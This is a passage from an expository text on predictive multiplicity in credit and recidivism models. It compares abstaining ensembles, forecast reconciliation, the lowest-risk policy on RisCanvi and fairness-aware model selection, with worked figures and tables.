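1. Train B models, each on a bootstrap sample of the original records.
2. Let every model decide about the person.
3. Compute the person's self-consistency from the number of acceptances and refusals.
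4. If it is at least κ, return the majority decision. Otherwise, abstain.

They use 101 models and set κ to 0.75, so at least 87 must agree. Raising κ to 0.9 would require 96.

On the Adult data with random forests, the ensemble was wrong about 8% of the people it classified, compared with 17% for single models. The error rate was close to 40% among the people it set aside, because when models split evenly on a person, about half the models are wrong.

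A variant that Cooper and colleagues call super ensembling abstains less often because each of its 101 voters is already an ensemble that decides by majority vote, so the voters disagree less. On Adult, its error rate among the people it decided on was 14%, lower than a single model's but well above 8%. Some people on whom the simple version would have abstained now get a confident answer that is often wrong.

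#### How much the guarantee is worth

Cooper and colleagues prove that abstaining can never lower self-consistency, but their proof depends on treating an abstention as agreeing with both an acceptance and a refusal. If one version of the system accepts an applicant and another sends her to a reviewer who refuses her, the two versions still count as agreeing.

Such ensembles also introduce a new threshold, between getting a decision and getting a review. Someone whom 86% of models accept will get a decision from about half of these ensembles and a review from the other half. Who gets reviewed is therefore still unstable, but this is milder than the original problem because hardly anyone gets an acceptance from one ensemble and a refusal from another.

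An older method, selective ensembles (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021), abstains only when it cannot determine which decision most models favour. Cooper and colleagues point out that one can be quite sure which decision has a majority even when that majority is tiny, in which case the decision is reliable but no less arbitrary.

#### Who gets set aside, and who decides

On Adult, the rule sets aside 28% of men and 11% of women. Cooper and colleagues think this may be reasonable, because predicting badly for one group is arguably worse than referring more of its members to another process. They also report that large differences are uncommon. Super ensembling made the shares set aside on Adult smaller and more equal. For mortgage applications in New York, however, the published gap in false negatives between Hispanic and other applicants grew from 0.7 percentage points for single forests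 to 1.1 with simple ensembling and 2.2 with super ensembling, because errors fell for both groups but fell further for non-Hispanic applicants.

Whether being set aside helps or harms someone depends on what happens next. A careful review within a day probably helps, but a month's delay may amount to a refusal.

The accuracy of the whole system also depends on the reviewers. Suppose the ensemble sets aside a quarter of applicants and is wrong about 8% of the rest. If the reviewers are wrong about 40% of the cases set aside, as the models were, the overall error is 16%, only slightly better than a single model's 17%. If they are wrong about 20%, it is 11%. Reviewers can do that much better than the models only if they have something the models lack, such as a conversation with the applicant or further documents. If they see only the same file, the decision may depend arbitrarily on the reviewer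 instead of the random seed.

The capacity for manual review also limits the method. With random forests on COMPAS, the 0.75 rule sets aside about half of all defendants, and a court that has to review that many cases by hand has gained little from the software. Computing time is a smaller constraint, since Cooper and colleagues report that even super ensembling takes under an hour on the common fairness data sets.

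### Reconciling two models

Averaging models or taking a vote among them doesn't tell us which of two conflicting models is right. Nobody can tell for one person, because nobody can observe the true probability that Ana repays. But with records from a large enough group, we can sometimes show that at least one of the models is wrong. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein built a procedure on this idea in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022).

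The user chooses two numbers, ε and α. Two models disagree about a person if their scores differ by more than ε, and the procedure continues as long as they disagree about at least a share α of people. It splits the people they disagree about into two groups, according to which model gives the higher score, and picks a large group. Within that group, the models' average scores differ by more than ε, so at least one model's average must differ from the actual repayment rate by ε/2 or more.

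Suppose the lender has 1,000 past borrowers, and model 1's score is much higher than model 2's for 100 of them. Their average score is 0.70 from model 1 and 0.40 from model 2, and 45 of them repaid. Model 1's average is therefore 0.25 too high, so the procedure subtracts 0.25 from its scores for this subset. It then looks for the next large disagreement and repeats the process until too few large disagreements are left. A new applicant gets the same corrections if the two original models differ about that applicant in the same way.

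Every correction makes the corrected model better. The yardstick is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's score and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. A correction lowers it by the subset's share of people times the square of the shift, here 0.1 × 0.25², or about 0.006. Since the Brier score cannot fall below zero, the corrections must come to an end. If the models start with Brier scores B₁ and B₂, the number of rounds is at most

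16 × ( B₁ + B₂ ) / ( α × ε² )

#### The tests

In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure on five data sets, including Adult, COMPAS and German credit records. They made pairs of about equally accurate models by varying the model type, the training records or the features. They set ε to 0.2 and α to 0.05, corrected each pair on one fifth of the data and tested it on another fifth.

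In 4,517 runs, the procedure never took more than seven rounds, although the theorem's upper bound was at least 344. Brier scores generally improved, and the share of people the models disagreed about fell to zero in nearly all cases. But under this measure, two models can count as agreeing when they give the same person scores of 0.41 and 0.59. Those scores lead to opposite decisions at a threshold of 0.5, so the people nearest the threshold again have no guarantee of getting the same decision from both models.

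For more than two models, Behzad and colleagues reconcile one pair, keep one of the results, reconcile it with the next model, and so on. The final model's Brier score was on average 0.032 better than a majority vote's and 0.012 better than that of a model picked at random. The first comparison may overstate the benefit of reconciliation, because a majority vote outputs only 0 or 1 and the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes. On the one task with a continuous outcome, a plain average of the models did better than reconciliation by 0.130.

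Reconciliation was much more robust to bad models than majority voting. When the team replaced models in a set with random predictors, two or three replacements were enough to spoil the majority vote, but the reconciled model still performed well as long as at least one real model remained.

The order of the models affects the result, though. On Adult, one order gave a final error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. On COMPAS, measures of the disagreement left within a set differed by more than 0.1 between some orders. Behzad and colleagues present the method as a non-arbitrary way to combine models, but they draw the order at random, so the result still depends partly on the random seed.

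#### What reconciliation does to fairness

Behzad and colleagues count a model as fair if it is accurate for a minority group. In their test, they took two trained models and replaced one model's predictions for the second-largest racial group with random numbers. After reconciliation, that model was almost as accurate for the group as the intact one. This result is useful to a lender if one of its models predicts poorly for some group, but few real models are as bad as random numbers.

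They also prove that a good model's accuracy for a group carries over to its partner if the group makes up at least √(4ε + 3α) of the population. With the settings in their tests, this minimum is 97%, so the theorem covers no minority group. Covering a group of 10% would require about ε = 0.001 and α = 0.002. The limit on the number of rounds would then be in the billions, and the lender would need reliable outcomes for subsets containing about one person in a thousand.

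None of this tests statistical parity or equalized odds, and reconciliation may well work against them. Suppose an intervention raised the scores of some applicants in group B to close a gap in acceptance rates. If the lender reconciles this model with the base model, the two disagree about the applicants whose scores the intervention raised. If fewer of those applicants repaid than the raised scores imply, reconciliation lowers their scores again and the gap reopens.

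The method requires outcomes for the people on whom the models disagree, and a lender has no outcomes for anyone it refused. It doesn't help people like Carl, whom all the models wrongly reject, because it never changes a score on which the models already agree. It is also hard to explain to an applicant, because the final score may include a correction made only because two models disagreed.

### Resolving doubt in the person's favour

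For RisCanvi, the risk tool used in Catalan prisons, Singh and Castillo keep all 78 of their scoring systems and give each prisoner the lowest score that any of them produces. The prediction is therefore "will not reoffend" if even one system predicts that. They base this on the legal principle of *favor rei*, under which doubt counts in the defendant's favour, and they describe the rule as a built-in appeal. A prisoner could hardly know that an equally good scoring system would have given a lower score, so the rule applies the lower score without the prisoner having to object.

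For the people released in 2019, the results were:

| | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Largest gap in false positive rates | Largest gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now in use | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% | 7.5 points | 15.0 points |
| Single scoring system, before the search for fairer ones | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% | 2.5 points | 5.9 points |
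| Lowest-risk policy | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% | 0.5 points | 5.9 points |

About 29% of these 1,881 people reoffended. Compared with the single scoring system, the lowest-risk policy wrongly marks about 200 fewer people as future reoffenders but misses about 77 more who do reoffend. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that the additional misses are worse for public safety, though the policy still misses far fewer reoffenders than the tool in use. The policy also had the highest balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders classified correctly) of the rules they compared. The other rules included using an ensemble, choosing a model at random for each person, and taking the highest risk.

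Part of that success probably comes from the training data. For releases from 2015 to 2018, the data include only people who reoffended, because nobody could yet know who would stay out of prison for five years. More than half of the training cases are therefore reoffenders, and the models predict reoffending too often, so any rule that lowers predictions will look good. Singh and Castillo mention this, but say that anyone who builds such a tool faces the same lag in the records. Raising the threshold of a single model might have worked about as well, but the main results do not include that comparison.

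The policy can fail badly in other cases. Suppose the lender accepts everyone whom at least one of the five models with rotating errors accepts. Each unqualified applicant is accepted by exactly one model, so the lender accepts all 20 people and is wrong about half of them. A majority vote of the same five models makes no errors.

Decisions under the policy also still depend on chance. Adding a model to the pool can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it, so the result depends on how many models the institution trains. If only 1% of the models from a training process would clear a prisoner, a pool of 78 independent models has a 54% chance of containing at least one that would, and two such pools would disagree about this prisoner half the time. A majority vote would give the same answer every time. The policy therefore makes decisions more stable when models are evenly split, which is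 where majority votes are unstable, but less stable when models nearly all agree. An institution that adopts it should fix the pool in advance and keep it.

The method's main advantage is that each result comes from one simple scoring system, so staff can show a prisoner which points added up to the score. Different prisoners may be scored by different systems, however. Finding these systems also takes more computing than their simplicity suggests. The team allowed four hours for each of ten initial searches and two more for each search for fairer models, or 60 hours in total at the one-point tolerance. Most of the improvement in the initial searches, though, came within the first half hour.

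Singh and Castillo limit their argument to punitive decisions, in which overestimating a person's risk harms that person. It does not apply to allocating kidneys or university places, where favouring one candidate means refusing another.

### Changing as few decisions as possible

The remedies described so far start from a collection of models. A lender with only one finished model can still choose a fairness intervention that changes few of its decisions. If an intervention changes at most a share c of the decisions in each of two retrained versions, it can add at most 2c to the disagreement between them.

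Jiang and Dobriban designed a post-processing method to meet fairness limits while changing few decisions. It first uses each group's ROC curve to find the true and false positive rates that would satisfy the limits with the least loss. It then looks for the mixture of thresholds that reaches those rates while changing the fewest decisions on average. On COMPAS and US census income data, the method met approximate versions of three standards at once: statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, which requires that the same share of accepted people in each group turn out to be true positives. It changed few decisions, and its loss of accuracy was close to the smallest possible.

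The lender's base model accepts 24 more people in group A than in group B, so closing the gap requires changing at least 24 of the 200 decisions, or 12%. Even an intervention that changes as few decisions as possible could in theory add 24 percentage points of disagreement. The guarantee is therefore strong only when the original gap is small.

Such methods do not make the base model more stable. If retraining that model changes its decision about Ana, the final decision after a light intervention will usually change too. Jiang and Dobriban also mix thresholds at random, so some people's outcomes still depend on chance.

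### Choosing the fairest of the accurate models

If two models are equally accurate, the lender can choose between them by another criterion, such as how equally they treat the groups. It can give that reason in public, which it could not do if it had simply picked a random seed. In the United States, it may also have a legal reason to choose this way. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a company can be liable for unequal outcomes if a less discriminatory alternative would have served its business equally well.

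Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, show how much such a search can gain. They treat a model simply as a list of yes-or-no decisions about N people, which makes 2 to the power N possible models. They start from the best possible classifier, which accepts everyone whose probability p of a positive outcome is above one half. Reversing the decision about one person raises the expected number of errors by

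w = | 2p − 1 |

Reversing a decision about someone with a probability of 0.5 does not change the expected number of errors, while reversing one about someone with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.8 expected errors. The Rashomon set then consists of all lists of reversals whose total increase in expected errors, divided by N, stays within the tolerance.

Lipton and colleagues found that using a separate threshold for each group closes a gap in acceptance rates with the least loss of accuracy. A computer only has to sort people by how much reversing their decisions would lower expected accuracy, then find the best number of reversals in each group. For the lender, if the 24 reversals that narrow the gap with the least loss each reduce the expected number of correct decisions by 0.1 on average, closing the whole gap lowers expected accuracy over 200 decisions by 24 × 0.1 / 200, or 1.2 percentage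 points.

On German credit records and a large set of health records, Dai and colleagues could remove the gap while losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy. On Adult, the loss was slightly more than two points. Models drawn at random from the same Rashomon sets were much less fair. Still, on the German data, with a tolerance of two points, picking the fairest of 40 random models would cut the gap by about 46%.

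These figures show what is possible, but a lender may not achieve them. Some of the lists may not match any model that training would produce. The team also estimated the probabilities from data and used the same estimates to measure accuracy and fairness. The parity solution is easier to use than most because it needs only one threshold per group. But the lender must use group membership when it decides, and lawyers disagree about when US law permits this.

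#### Who bears the changes

A wider tolerance gives the lender more models to choose from and puts more people's decisions in play. For large data sets, Dai and colleagues derive the probability that a model drawn at random from the Rashomon set reverses the best classifier's decision about someone:

q = 1 / ( 1 + exp( C × w ) )

C depends on the data and shrinks as the tolerance grows. If C is 20, a person with a probability of 0.5 faces a reversal half the time, and a person with 0.6 only 2% of the time. If C is 5, the second person faces a reversal 27% of the time. On the German data, a two-point tolerance reversed 12% of decisions on average.

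A deliberate search also changes who is affected. Each reversal moves the rate of a small group further, so closing a gap with the fewest reversals tends to mean changing decisions in the smaller group. On the German data, at the tolerance where the gap disappears, the fairest model reversed 11.6% of decisions about women and 3.3% of those about men. Random models reversed 6.2% and 5.1%. Dai and colleagues describe this as exposing women to more arbitrary decisions, which seems too harsh. Their method only turns refusals into acceptances in the group with the lower rate, so if that group was women, as it appears to have been, the women gained from every reversal. And since the method picks the closest cases first, the lender can explain why it chose those women rather than others.

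Choosing by fairness does not settle which model to use, because several models may tie, and the one with the smallest measured gap may rank first by chance in the test sample. The probabilities that determine the order also come from a trained model, so training it with another seed could change which people are borderline cases.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Stability | Accuracy | Gap between groups | Computing | Explaining a decision | What stays arbitrary |
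|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | High, except near the threshold | Usually rises | Can widen | 17 to 30 fair models in tests | Hard | Even splits, choice of data and method |
| Abstention | High where the ensemble decides | Depends on reviewers | Depends on reviewers | About 100 models | Easy to say why a case went to review | Who gets a review, what the reviewer decides |
| Reconciliation | Scores become similar | Usually rises | Untested for parity and equalized odds | Two models and a few corrections | Hard | Order of models, small differences at the threshold |
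| Lowest-risk policy | Fixed once the pool is fixed | Rose on RisCanvi, can collapse elsewhere | Small on RisCanvi | 60 hours of searching | Easy, one scoring system per person | Size and make-up of the pool |
| Fewest changes | Limits what the intervention adds | Falls slightly | Within the chosen limit | One model | Fairly easy, apart from random draws | The base model's seed, the draw |
| Fairest accurate model | One model, chosen for a reason | Falls, within the tolerance | Smallest available | Fast once probabilities are known | Easy with group thresholds | Estimated probabilities, ties |

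Several of these remedies can be combined. In an earlier example, scores had a spread of 0.05 across seeds, 2% of people fell in each hundredth of the scale near the threshold, and two retrained models disagreed about 11% of people. Averaging 30 base models reduces the spread to about 0.009 and the disagreement to about 2%. The lender could then set one threshold per group on the averaged scores, which closes the gap with few changes and no random draws, and refer everyone within 0.02 of their group's threshold, about 8% of applicants, to a human reviewer. Almost nobody outside that band would get opposite decisions from two versions of the system. These figures are calculated rather than measured in an experiment, and they assume that scores vary independently from seed to seed.

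The remaining 8% need more evidence, if the lender can get it. If the lender can't and loans are scarce, an open lottery at least makes it clear that chance decides.

Not everyone can use this combination. A lender that isn't allowed to consider group membership can't use group thresholds and has to build fairness into training, where it will probably need the ensemble most. A prison service that must justify each score may prefer one simple model, or a fixed pool with the lowest-risk rule, to a more stable average that nobody can explain. A customer who buys predictions from a vendor can't retrain the model, so changing as few decisions as possible may be the only one of these remedies available.
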